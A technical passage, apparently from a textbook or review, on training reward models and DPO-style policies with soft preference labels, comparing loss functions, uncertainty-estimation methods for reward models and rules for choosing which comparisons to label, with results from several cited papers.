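Label smoothing produces soft labels without collecting more votes. It replaces every 1 with 1 − ε and every 0 with ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.1. With ε = 0.1, every label becomes 0.9 or 0.1, and the loss on each comparison is lowest at a gap of 2.2 in favor of the preferred response. Smoothing is a useful control because if smoothed labels work as well as real vote shares, the developer need not pay for the extra votes.

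Kohli made this comparison on the sentence pairs that had 100 human judgments each. In the smoothed labels, some of the majority answer's probability is spread evenly over the three possible answers. In the table, lower KL divergence and higher entropy correlation are better.

| Training labels | KL divergence, clearest third | KL divergence, middle third | KL divergence, most divisive third | Entropy correlation |
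|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed to 0.80 / 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| Smoothed to 0.67 / 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 | 0.446 |
| Vote shares of 100 people | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 | 0.643 |

Over all items, the best of five levels of smoothing lowered the KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.175, and the real vote shares lowered it to 0.136. Smoothing therefore achieved more than half of the improvement without using the vote shares. But no level of smoothing improved the entropy correlation over majority votes. Smoothing makes the model less confident on every item and cannot teach it which items divide people. With heavy smoothing, the model fitted the divisive items better than with real votes, but its error on the clear items more than doubled. Smoothing may be enough for a developer who only wants to curb overconfidence,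 but finding contested comparisons requires real votes.

Developers also smooth labels to allow for mistakes, but this moves the average label further from the true preference rate. Suppose people prefer the first response 70% of the time, but one label in ten gets flipped by accident. The recorded rate is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Smoothing with an ε of 0.1 lowers the average label to 0.66 × 0.9 + 0.34 × 0.1 ≈ 0.63, compared with the true rate of 0.7.

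Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive a loss that removes this bias. It subtracts the loss for the opposite label where smoothing would add it:

loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

With an ε of 0.1, this loss has the same gradient as replacing the labels 1 and 0 with 1.125 and −0.125. These cannot be probabilities, but when 66% of the labels are 1, their average is 0.66 × 1.125 − 0.34 × 0.125 = 0.70, the true rate. In tests with added label noise on film reviews and a public dataset of helpful and harmless answers, policies trained with this loss did better than those trained with ordinary or smoothed labels.

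The correction has drawbacks. No predicted probability can reach 1.125, so training on a single comparison still pushes the gap towards infinity, and the method relies on averaging over many comparisons. The paper's bound on the policy's error also grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 when 10% of labels are flipped and 5 when 40% are. The developer has to know ε or tune it on held-out data. If minority votes reflect real preferences rather than mistakes, correcting for them makes the model overconfident.

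### Four losses for training a policy

In DPO, the policy itself supplies the reward gap. Let h be the difference between the two responses' log ratios:

h = log(policy's probability of the first / starting model's probability of the first) − the same for the second

The reward gap is then β × h, where β is the strength of the drift penalty. If h is 2, training has multiplied the odds of the first response over the second by e², or about 7.4. The table shows four losses for a comparison in which the first response is the favourite, along with the value of h that minimizes each loss when q is 0.7 and β is 0.1.

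| Method | Loss | Lowest at |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with a hard label | −log sigmoid(βh) | No finite h |
| Conservative DPO | −q × log sigmoid(βh) − (1 − q) × log sigmoid(−βh) | h = 8.5 |
| IPO with a soft target | (h − (2q − 1) / (2β))² | h = 2 |
| Geometric DPO | −log sigmoid((2q − 1)βh) | No finite h |

Conservative DPO is soft cross-entropy applied to a policy. Its original version used the same ε for every comparison, which is label smoothing, and later versions gave each comparison its own q. When q is 0.7, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of 0.85, which means an h of 8.5 when β is 0.1. The odds of the first response over the second have then risen about 4,800-fold. Even a mild preference can correspond to a change this large because whole responses have tiny probabilities, and the odds between two of them can change enormously during training.

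*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced identity preference optimization (IPO) because hard labels can make DPO's penalty on drift ineffective. If 80% of people prefer the first of two responses, but the few who were asked all chose it, DPO's loss is lowest when the second response has a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. The paper suggests that ordinary RLHF suffers less from this in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite.

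IPO uses a squared loss with a finite target. With a hard label, the target for h is 1/(2β) if the first response wins and −1/(2β) if the second wins, which are 5 and −5 in the example. A squared loss is lowest at the average of its targets, so 70% of labels at 5 and 30% at −5 give an h of 2. This is also the soft target, (2 × 0.7 − 1) / 0.2. As with cross-entropy, single votes and exact soft labels give the same result on average.

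Where an IPO policy fits a comparison exactly, the preference probability is 0.5 + βh. The Bradley–Terry formula does not apply to IPO policies and would give a different answer. For example, if h is 2 and βh is 0.2, the probability is 70%, but the Bradley–Terry formula would give 55%. With more than two responses, the best h for a pair is the difference between the two responses' average win rates, divided by β. IPO therefore rewards responses according to Borda count, which is also how the Bradley–Terry fit ranks them.

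Geometric DPO replaces each response's probability with a weighted geometric average of the two responses' probabilities. For the winner this is (probability of the first)^q × (probability of the second)^(1 − q), and for the loser the exponents are swapped. After taking logarithms, the only change from ordinary DPO is that h is multiplied by 2q − 1. This factor is 0.4 when q is 0.7, 0.9 when q is 0.95, and 0 for a tie. Geometric DPO is therefore ordinary DPO with a smaller β for less certain comparisons.

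The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the reward gap βh to widen when q is 0.7 and all three methods use the same β. A negative number means the loss narrows the gap.

| Reward gap | DPO with a hard label | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

Conservative and geometric DPO start with the same gradient, but only conservative DPO stops widening the gap once the model's implied preference probability reaches 70%. Geometric DPO slows the gap's early growth on uncertain comparisons but does not limit its size. At large gaps, its gradient is larger than ordinary DPO's because its smaller β makes the loss flatten out later.

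### Fitting preferences or writing good responses

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (Furuta et al., 2024) introduced geometric DPO and compared it with the alternatives. The researchers trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model, on Reddit summaries, helpful answers, harmless answers and plans for everyday tasks such as going to the cinema. They got the soft labels from a larger model, PaLM 2-L, by taking the probability it gave to each answer and averaging over both orders of the responses.

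Most of the comparisons in the existing datasets had labels near 0.5 or above 0.95. The researchers therefore built more closely matched pairs, each with a good response from the dataset and one written by PaLM 2-L. Each of the four training sets had between 42,000 and 93,000 comparisons. The table shows how often PaLM 2-L, acting as judge, preferred the trained policy's response to one of its own.

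| Training data | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO | IPO | IPO with soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% | 20.4% | 19.7% |
| Helpful answers | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| Harmless answers | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% | 80.4% | 81.9% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% | 56.2% | 55.2% |

Geometric DPO beat ordinary and conservative DPO on all four datasets, and its lead over ordinary DPO was 2 to 3 percentage points. Conservative DPO used the same soft labels but usually did worse than ordinary DPO with hard labels. The gap between those two was largest on the plans, where moderate labels were common. Against plans written by GPT-4, conservative DPO won 35.7% of the time, ordinary DPO 66.2% and geometric DPO 72.4%. Soft targets also did not help IPO on three of the four datasets.

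Yet when the researchers used the trained policies to predict which of two plans the AI judge would prefer, conservative DPO did best. All three methods did well on pairs like those in training. When one of the plans came from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 instead of a person, ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 94% to 62% and 66%, and conservative DPO had the highest average accuracy of the three. Furuta and colleagues call this an "objective mismatch" because fitting the distribution of preferences is a different goal from producing the best response.

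"Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels" illustrates the mismatch between modeling preferences and choosing good actions with a toy problem. The problem has 100 possible actions, and the starting policy often picks ones with low rewards. Conservative DPO learned the preference probabilities accurately, but the action its policy chose most often still had a low reward. Ordinary and geometric DPO exaggerated the differences in reward, which moved their policies to better actions.

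A smaller example shows why this happens. Suppose the starting model is four times as likely to write a dull answer as a good one, and 70% of people prefer the good one. With a β of 1, fitting that 70% exactly multiplies the odds of the good answer by 7/3. The dull answer is still more likely, by 4 to 2.3, so a system that always outputs its most likely answer will give the dull one. Fitting a mistaken estimate of 90% would multiply the odds by 9, and the system would give the good answer.

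The developer can also fix the mismatch by lowering β. At a β of 0.5, the correct preference probability of 70% multiplies the odds by (7/3)², or 5.4, which makes the good answer the more likely one. The preference probabilities stay accurate, but the policy drifts further from its starting point. Exaggerating the reward gaps has the same effect as weakening the penalty on drift, but does so less openly.

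This matters for the trial because the methods used different values of β. On three of the four datasets, β was 0.1 for conservative and ordinary DPO, the value in the original DPO paper, and 0.3 for geometric DPO. With these settings, the initial gradient on h for a comparison labelled 0.7 is 0.06 under geometric DPO and 0.02 under conservative DPO. On the plans, the researchers tried several values of β for ordinary and geometric DPO, and ordinary DPO did best at 0.1, the lowest they tried. They report no such search for conservative DPO, so a lower β might have reduced the difference.

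They also ran each setting only once. Their significance tests account for variation in the test prompts but not between training runs, which matters for differences of 2 or 3 points. They used PaLM 2-L to supply the labels, to help choose which version of each policy to keep, and to judge the results, so a method that learned that model's quirks would look better than it was.

Geometric DPO also came first and conservative DPO last on the plans when the researchers trained two sizes of Gemma, an open-weight Google model. With the larger one, the win rates were 82.6% for geometric, 79.6% for ordinary and 74.3% for conservative DPO. The order stayed the same after they flipped up to 30% of the labels. The benefit of geometric averaging was smaller with the original pairs of responses, where moderate labels are rare. When the researchers mixed the helpful and harmless datasets, which often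 call for conflicting behaviour, geometric DPO still came first, but conservative DPO beat ordinary DPO by 72.7% to 71.6% on helpfulness and 72.4% to 70.3% on harmlessness.

Together, these results are reasonable evidence that geometric DPO is a good way to train a policy. They are not evidence that the resulting probabilities are right, and the formula gives reasons to expect that they are wrong. For any q above 0.5, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the predicted probability toward 1 whether the label is 0.7 or 0.95. The gaps grew less than with ordinary DPO in Furuta and colleagues' runs, but their final size depends on when training stops.

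More precise labels can make the problem worse. Suppose ten similar comparisons get one vote each, seven for the concise answer and three for the long one. With hard labels, geometric DPO is the same as ordinary DPO, and a model that treats the comparisons alike settles at a 70% probability for the concise answer being preferred. If the developer replaces each vote with an accurate soft label of 0.7 for the concise answer, all ten comparisons push the gap in that answer's favor without limit.

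Geometric DPO also ignores ties, because its gradient is zero when q is 0.5. Furuta and colleagues see this as an advantage, since they see no need to train on equally good answers. But ties carry information. If a model has learned to score longer answers higher, a tie between a long and a short answer is evidence against doing so. Conservative DPO uses ties to bring the two answers' scores together, as Christiano and colleagues' early system did.

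The choice between the losses therefore depends on how the developer will use the trained model. A separate reward model whose probabilities will guide active learning or flag contested comparisons should be trained with soft cross-entropy. The developer can then decide how far the policy may drift when training the policy. If the only goal is a policy that writes better responses, geometric DPO is worth trying.

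### When q measures something else

Later methods also use soft labels. *Distributionally robust* training prepares a model for data that differ somewhat from its training set, and *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to DPO. With hard labels, the method's loss is exactly the ordinary DPO loss, so it adds no protection. The paper suggests getting q from averaged votes, AI judges or reward models, or from label smoothing where each comparison has only one vote.

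However, a soft label helps only if it measures what the model is supposed to learn. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a case where hard labels worked better for training a process reward model, which scores each step of a mathematical solution instead of comparing whole responses. To label a step, the researchers had a model finish the solution eight times from that point, and the soft label reflected how often it succeeded. With 3 million training examples, soft and hard labels performed about equally well. After the researchers filtered out unreliable labels, leaving 1.5 million examples, hard labels did substantially better than soft ones.

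The paper's explanation is that a step is either correct or not. A correct step can still have a soft label well below 1 because the model made mistakes later, so the label partly measures how hard the rest of the problem is. Eight attempts also give only a rough estimate. Neither objection applies when the label is the share of votes from a large number of the people whose preferences the model should predict.

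They do apply to some labels from AI judges. Besides the standard digits, Pavlovic and colleagues had people relabel ambiguous digits whose images and probabilities both came from neural networks. The human majority disagreed with the original label on about a third of these images. Networks easily learned the synthetic probabilities, but their uncertainty did not match that of people. In the trial of geometric DPO, the AI judge agreed with human judges on 81% of a sample of plans. That figure shows how often they preferred the same plan, but not whether 70% of people would prefer a response that the judge rated at 0.7.

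## Measuring what a reward model does not know

The Pell Grant and organ comparisons can both get a p of 50%, but only in the organ comparison is this because the model lacks evidence. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) shows that the difference appears when a model has to predict two labels for the same item. If people split evenly, the chance that two random labellers both pick the first response is 25%, and one person's choice doesn't help to predict the next. If nearly everyone agrees but the model has no evidence about which response they prefer, that chance is close to 50%, and a single label is almost enough to determine which one it is.

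An ordinary reward model cannot represent this. It outputs one p, so the only way to predict two labels is to multiply p by itself, which gives 25% in both cases. Osband and colleagues prove that a model can have a low log loss on single labels and still lead to decisions no better than random guesses, whereas a low log loss on joint predictions of many labels guarantees near-optimal decisions.

The usual remedy is to keep several plausible versions of the reward model, each with its own p. The variance of a label then splits into two parts:

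average p × (1 − average p) = variance of p between versions + average of p(1 − p)

The variance between versions measures epistemic uncertainty, and the average of p(1 − p) measures aleatoric uncertainty. The table shows two cases with two versions each.

| Predictions of the two versions | Average p | Variance between versions | Average of p(1 − p) | Chance that a second label matches the first |
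|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 82% |

The methods below differ mainly in how they produce these versions and how much that costs.

### Training several models

The most direct method is to train a full ensemble of reward models that differ in their random seed and sometimes, as in Christiano and colleagues' system, in their sample of the comparisons. Their predictions are meant to match where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere.

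Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much similarly trained reward models diverge. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in random seed, then trained five reward models from each copy. The 25 models of each size were almost equally accurate on comparisons like those in training. The smallest averaged 65.8% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But when two models from different pretrained copies each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

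Models that shared their pretraining agreed more often, partly because they made the same mistakes. An ensemble whose members differ only in their fine-tuning therefore understates the uncertainty. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had suspected this in 2022, after finding only a weak correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its errors. Separate pretraining doesn't fully solve the problem. In one of Eisenstein and colleagues' examples, every member gave a high score to a wordy reply that failed to answer the question, so the error could not be detected from disagreement among them.

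Few developers can afford to pretrain five language models, so most use cheaper ensembles. One option is to run each response once through a frozen language model, which turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding, and to train several small networks, or heads, on the embeddings. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, used 20 heads with two layers of 128 units each. The reward is the average of the heads' scores, and the uncertainty is their standard deviation. A penalty pulls each head towards its own random starting weights, so that the heads don't all converge on the same function. However, all the heads depend on the same embedding, so none can take into account information it leaves out, such as whether an answer gives the right wind pressure for an organ pipe.

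Another option is to give each ensemble member its own low-rank adapter (LoRA). An adapter leaves a large weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has about 131,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W. Members can then change how the model represents a response, which separate heads can't do. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) reports in its review of earlier work that adapter ensembles helped about as much as full ensembles when used to pick the best of several responses, while ensembles of last layers helped little. Other researchers found that ordinary adapters were too similar to one another and added a penalty to make them differ.

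Dropout removes the need to train several models. It switches off random units in a network, normally only during training. If the developer leaves it on at prediction time and repeats the prediction with 20 random patterns, one model gives 20 scores. *RewardUQ* applied dropout in this way just before the output layer of a DPO policy. The method takes little compute, but Osband and colleagues note that its results can be a very poor approximation to the uncertainty that probability theory implies. The developer chooses the dropout rate, which strongly affects the spread of the scores, and the spread is not guaranteed to shrink as more labels are collected.

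### A Bayesian linear head

Instead of training several versions, a developer can calculate a probability distribution over the weights of one model. This is simplest when the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding z, with weights θ:

reward = θ · z

Before training, the method assumes that each weight comes from a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1/λ. Training finds the most probable weights, θ*. The Laplace approximation then treats the distribution around θ* as a bell curve whose width depends on how sharply the loss curves there. If a small change in a weight raises the loss steeply, the data have determined that weight well. If the loss barely changes, many values remain plausible. For comparisons whose embeddings differ by d = z₁ − z₂, this gives:

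H = λI + sum over training comparisons of p(1 − p) d dᵀ

θ is approximately normal, with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹

variance of a reward = zᵀ H⁻¹ z

variance of a reward gap = dᵀ H⁻¹ d

Here I is the identity matrix. The covariance H⁻¹ contains the variance of each weight and how the weights' errors go together.

Suppose an embedding has only two features, conciseness and accuracy, and λ is 1. In 100 training comparisons, the two responses differ by one unit of conciseness and are equally accurate, and p is near 0.5. Each comparison adds about 0.25 to the conciseness entry of H, which rises from 1 to about 26. The standard deviation of the reward gap is then √(1/26), or about 0.2, for a new comparison that differs only by one unit of conciseness, but still 1 for a comparison that differs only by one unit of accuracy. Another 300 labels on conciseness would roughly halve the standard deviation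 for conciseness and leave the one for accuracy unchanged.

A comparison with a p of 0.9 adds only 0.09 per unit, because its label is more predictable. *RewardUQ* leaves out the p(1 − p) weights, as some earlier work did, so that H can be updated by addition when new labels arrive. Its published formulas average the loss over n comparisons when fitting the model's weights but sum over them in H. The same λ therefore represents a prior n times as strong in the first formula as in the second. A developer who copies the formulas should correct this mismatch.

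*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) extended the Laplace approximation to adapters, which reduced the problem from about a billion attention weights to about 6 million adapter weights. The developer trains the adapter as usual and calculates the uncertainty afterwards, so the predictions at θ* don't change. The variance formula is the same, except that the gradient of the output with respect to the adapter weights replaces z (*Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, 2026). A full H for 6 million weights would have 36 trillion entries, so the method approximates it with products of much smaller matrices. Yang and colleagues applied the method to reward models and found that the estimated uncertainty grew as a search over more responses turned up ones further from the training data.

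Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, used the exact H for only the last layer, which has about 512 weights. They tested it on a reward model built from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and used another reward model as the simulated labeller. The system used its uncertainty to choose which responses to compare, and a setting shifted the emphasis from uncertain opponents to strong ones. After 1,400 labels, the reward model's accuracy was 57.7% to 59.7% across five settings, compared with 56.1% when responses were chosen at random. After 3,500 labels, it was 58.7% to 63.5%, compared with 54.9% for random choice.

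The results favour the method but are weak evidence that its uncertainty estimates are good. The first set of results averages three runs, and the second comes from one. The baseline got worse with more labels, which suggests the results vary a lot between runs. With 3,500 labels, the best setting chose strong opponents and ignored the variance of the win probability. Training also changed about 6 million weights in the last two layers, so the calculation left out the uncertainty in nearly all of them.

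### Fixed random networks

An epistemic neural network takes an extra input, called an index. If its prediction changes with the index, the model is uncertain in a way that more data might resolve. An ordinary ensemble fits this description, because the index can simply be the number of the member. Osband and colleagues propose a cheaper design called an epinet, a small network that reads the main model's internal features and the index. The score is the sum of three parts:

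score = main model's score + trained part + fixed random part

The fixed part, or prior network, has random weights that never change. Suppose that for three values of the index, it adds −1.2, 0.3 and 1.0 to the reward gap of a familiar comparison, and the main model predicts a gap of 0. If 70% of people prefer the first response, the correct gap is 0.85, so the trained part learns to add 2.05, 0.55 and −0.15, which brings all three totals to 0.85. On an unfamiliar comparison, such as one about church organs, the trained part hasn't learned to cancel the random part, so the totals should differ. Ordinary heads trained on the same data may extrapolate in the same way, and adding fixed random networks helps make their predictions differ.

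The size of the random part determines how uncertain the model is before it has seen any data, and Osband and colleagues call the choice of this size essential for good performance. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, a network with an epinet had a lower log loss on joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, although it had fewer weights than two of those networks combined.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, applied the same principle to a reward model with 9 billion weights. They added 100 fixed random networks and 100 trained ones to its last layer, which increased the number of weights by less than 5%. The trained networks learn from the comparisons without changing the large model, whose updates come from a separate head that supplies the ordinary reward. This design makes a hundred versions practical, but they still share one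 representation of each response.

### Updating after every label

All these methods require further training whenever new labels arrive, which is slow if a system asks for one label at a time. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents PreferenceEKF, which avoids most of this training. It uses an extended Kalman filter, which engineers have long used to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Here the filter tracks the weights of a reward model and treats each label as a measurement.

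The filter needs a covariance matrix, which has 25 million entries for a network with 5,000 weights. Zhou and Biyik therefore let the weights vary in only 200 directions, which reduces the matrix to 40,000 entries. To find these directions, they trained the network on eight labelled comparisons, recorded its weights during training and identified the directions in which the weights had varied most.

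A simplified version with a single unknown, the reward gap of one comparison, shows how an update works. Let m be its estimated mean, v its variance and V the noise variance assigned to a label:

1. Compute p from m, and the slope h = p(1 − p), which is how fast p changes with the gap.
2. Compute the expected variance of the observation, s = h²v + V, and the gain, k = hv / s.
3. Add k × (label − p) to m, and subtract k²s from v.

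Suppose m is 0, v is 1, and V is 0.07, the value that Zhou and Biyik used. Then p is 0.5, h is 0.25 and k is about 1.9. A label of 1 raises m to 0.94 and p to 0.72, and lowers v to 0.53. The filter can then discard the label.

This update is large because the noise variance V is set to only 0.07. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the variance of a label is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an evenly matched comparison and falls to 0.07 only when p is about 92%. Setting V to 0.25 would raise m to just 0.40 and lower v to 0.80. A constant of 0.07 is reasonable for mostly predictable labels, but it makes the filter too confident about comparisons that divide people. Zhou and Biyik report that performance was sensitive to all the noise settings.

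The tests used 12 sets of recorded behaviour from D4RL, a collection of simulated control tasks such as running, twirling a pen in a robot hand and moving through a maze. A simulated labeller compared clips of 50 steps and chose the worse clip in roughly 5% to 15% of comparisons. Each method received the 8 initial labels and 60 more, either for random comparisons or for those it predicted would be most informative. The baselines were an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation over the whole network, and last-layer Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slow method that samples plausible weights for the final layer.

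The table compares how well the methods predicted held-out labels throughout training. The score is the area under the log-likelihood curve (log-likelihood is the negative of log loss), averaged over 12 runs per task.

| Method | Lead of PreferenceEKF, both choosing comparisons actively | Gain from active over random choice |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | – | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Ensemble of five | 0.05 | 0.12 |
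| Dropout | 0.25 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Laplace | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.03 |

PreferenceEKF predicted the labels best or tied for best. With active selection it took 12 minutes, compared with 355 for Laplace and 780 for MCMC, and it was about five times as fast as the ensemble. Its lead remained when every method used five sampled models. The baselines retrained on all earlier labels after each new one, which explains much of the difference in time. When Zhou and Biyik limited them to PreferenceEKF's compute budget, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace no longer learned the preferences properly.

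The method performed almost as well with randomly chosen comparisons, so its advantage over the other methods didn't come from choosing better ones. The claim that it was also the best calibrated calls for caution, because that test covered only one task and three runs. The data also always stored the winning clip second, so every label was the same. Unless the researchers grouped predictions by confidence in whichever clip the model favoured, the second clip would win 100% of the time in every group, and a model would score better by being more confident, even if it were no better calibrated.

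None of the five methods predicted crowdsourced human labels well, and active selection didn't help any of them on these labels. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the filter's single bell curve doesn't fit labellers with different preferences. Policies also performed about equally well whichever method was used to train their reward models. The main tests used networks with two layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of large language models.

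### Models that predict their own variance

Some reward models output an average reward and a variance for each response. The variance mostly reflects noise in the labels rather than what the model doesn't know. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models of this kind to detect hidden context, such as the labellers' family income in the Pell Grant example.

*RewardUQ* explains that these models assume each reward varies randomly around its average. This pulls the preference probability towards 50%. A reward gap of 2.2 normally gives 90%, but if each reward has a standard deviation of 2, the probability falls to about 75%. The model learns a large variance where labels are hard to predict, and more labels of the same kind will not reduce it. On unfamiliar responses, the predicted variance is a guess and may be small.

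A single comparison cannot show whether the variance is right, either, because a 75% preference could come from a gap of 2.2 with these large variances or from a gap of 1.1 with no variance. Telling the two apart requires looking at the pattern across many comparisons.

To measure both kinds of uncertainty, a developer can train an ensemble of such models. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes designs of this kind. The average of the members' predicted variances estimates the label noise, and the spread of their predicted averages estimates the model's ignorance. *UBP2* (2026), a method for teaching robots from preferences, warns that ensemble disagreement can mix label noise with ignorance. For its reward model, it uses the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which measures how much more uncertain the members' pooled prediction is than their individual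 predictions are on average.

### Uncertain scores and certain comparisons

Members of an ensemble can give two responses very different scores and still predict the same preference between them. Because only the reward gap affects p, each member can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing the loss. One member might score two responses 3 and 1, and another 13 and 11. The members' scores for each response differ by 10, but both members predict a gap of 2 and a preference probability of 88%. A learner that measured uncertainty by the spread of individual scores would select this comparison for labeling, even though the members agree completely on the preference.

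Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison, which moves both members' scores towards 1 and −1. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and notes that developers often overlook it. The penalty acts directly only on the training prompts. Calculating each member's gap first, then measuring the spread of those gaps, removes the constant for every prompt.

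Gaps also solve a problem with confidence bounds. *RewardUQ* calculates a lower and an upper bound for each reward. To get the highest plausible preference probability, it combines the upper bound of the first reward with the lower bound of the second. This assumes that the model overrates one response as much as is plausible while underrating the other just as much. But the errors of two responses to the same prompt are often similar, and similar errors cancel in the gap:

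variance of gap = variance of first reward + variance of second reward − 2 × covariance

Suppose the estimated gap is 1.5, each reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the bounds lie two standard deviations from the estimate.

| How the developer calculates the bounds | Standard deviation of the gap | Range of p |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds for each reward | Not used | 8% to 99.6% |
| From the gap, errors independent | 1.41 | 21% to 99% |
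| From the gap, errors correlated at 0.9 | 0.45 | 65% to 92% |

Separate bounds on the two responses' rewards leave open which response is better, even though it is fairly certain to be the first when the errors are positively correlated. The bounds give the right range for the difference in reward only if the errors are perfectly negatively correlated. The Bayesian head avoids this problem if the developer uses dᵀH⁻¹d as the variance of the difference, because it includes the covariance.

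Asghari and colleagues go further and calculate the variance of p across their 100 networks, which also gives less weight to disagreement that hardly affects the prediction. If two networks give gaps of 4 and 6, their probabilities are 98% and 99.8%, while gaps of −1 and 1 are equally far apart but give 27% and 73%. One of their examples is a prompt to classify a remark as positive or negative. Among pairs drawn from 16 responses, the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." had the lowest variance, and the pair "positive" and "Neutral." had the highest.

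### Comparing the methods

*RewardUQ* compared four methods under the same conditions: 20 small heads, eight adapters, dropout on a DPO policy with 20 random patterns, and the Bayesian linear head. The researchers started from Qwen3, a general-purpose family of language models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion weights that had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons. Because the adapters and dropout take a lot of compute, the researchers ran them only on models of up to 4 billion weights. They tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons, and also trained on two other datasets. They tested everything on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

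To rank the methods, they called a prediction confident if the two responses' reward intervals did not overlap. With A as the model's accuracy, C as the share of comparisons it got right confidently and W as the share it got wrong confidently, the ranking score is:

score = C / (A + 0.2(1 − A)) − W / ((1 − A) + 0.2A)

A model that is right 80% of the time, confidently right 50% of the time and confidently wrong 5% of the time scores 0.60 − 0.14 = 0.46. If the confident errors double to 10%, the score falls to 0.32. The 0.2 is a compromise between 0, where the score would ignore overall accuracy, and 1, where the score of an always-confident model would depend only on its accuracy.

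The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. The Bayesian head and the small heads can't change the embeddings they receive, so they did much better on the Skywork models, which were already trained on preferences. On the general-purpose models, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which can change the embeddings. Scores improved less and less as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They point out that most earlier work started from general-purpose models and could probably have done better with models already trained on preferences.

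Calibration differed little between the methods. The expected calibration error, an average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, was below 0.1 for the two Qwen3 models examined in detail, which have 0.6 and 4 billion weights. The smaller model's predictions clustered around 50%, and its more confident predictions were slightly overconfident. The error of the bounds was below 0.01 for these two models and mostly below 0.04 across all the experiments, but it rose sharply for the small heads on the 32-billion-weight model.

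The bound error is easy to keep low, however, because it counts only bounds that are too narrow. Bounds of 0% and 100% would have no error. The ranking score does penalize wide intervals, but it has the same problem with separate bounds, so it can count a prediction as unconfident even when the gap is known precisely. The researchers also set the bounds at two standard deviations for the small heads and dropout but at half a standard deviation for the Bayesian head, which affects how many predictions count as confident.

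*RewardUQ* left out policy training to keep the quality of the estimates separate from the many other things that affect a policy, so it can't show which method would best prevent a policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Its most useful result for a developer choosing an estimator is that a reward model already trained on many comparisons is a better starting point than a general-purpose model. A Bayesian head on such a model is a reasonable first choice because it needs little compute, provided that the developer calculates the uncertainty of the gap and remembers that the estimate leaves out any uncertainty about the frozen model beneath the head.

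## Rules for choosing the next comparison

Active learning repeats four steps:

1. Generate several responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. Score the possible comparisons with a selection rule, which uses the reward model's predictions and often its uncertainty.
3. Send the highest-scoring ones to labellers.
4. Refit the reward model on all the labels so far.

There are far more possible comparisons than a developer can afford to label. Ten responses to one prompt form 45 pairs, so 500 prompts give 22,500 comparisons. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) used selection rules to pick between 125 and 1,000 of these in each round. The best rule depends on whether the developer wants an accurate reward model, a good policy or a dataset for later use.

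### Near-ties

The simplest rule picks the comparisons with p closest to 50%. These are also the comparisons with the highest entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a label is:

h(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of the predicted preference is 1 bit at 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. The near-tie rule, which picks the comparison with a prediction closest to 50%, needs only one reward model and avoids labeling obvious comparisons.

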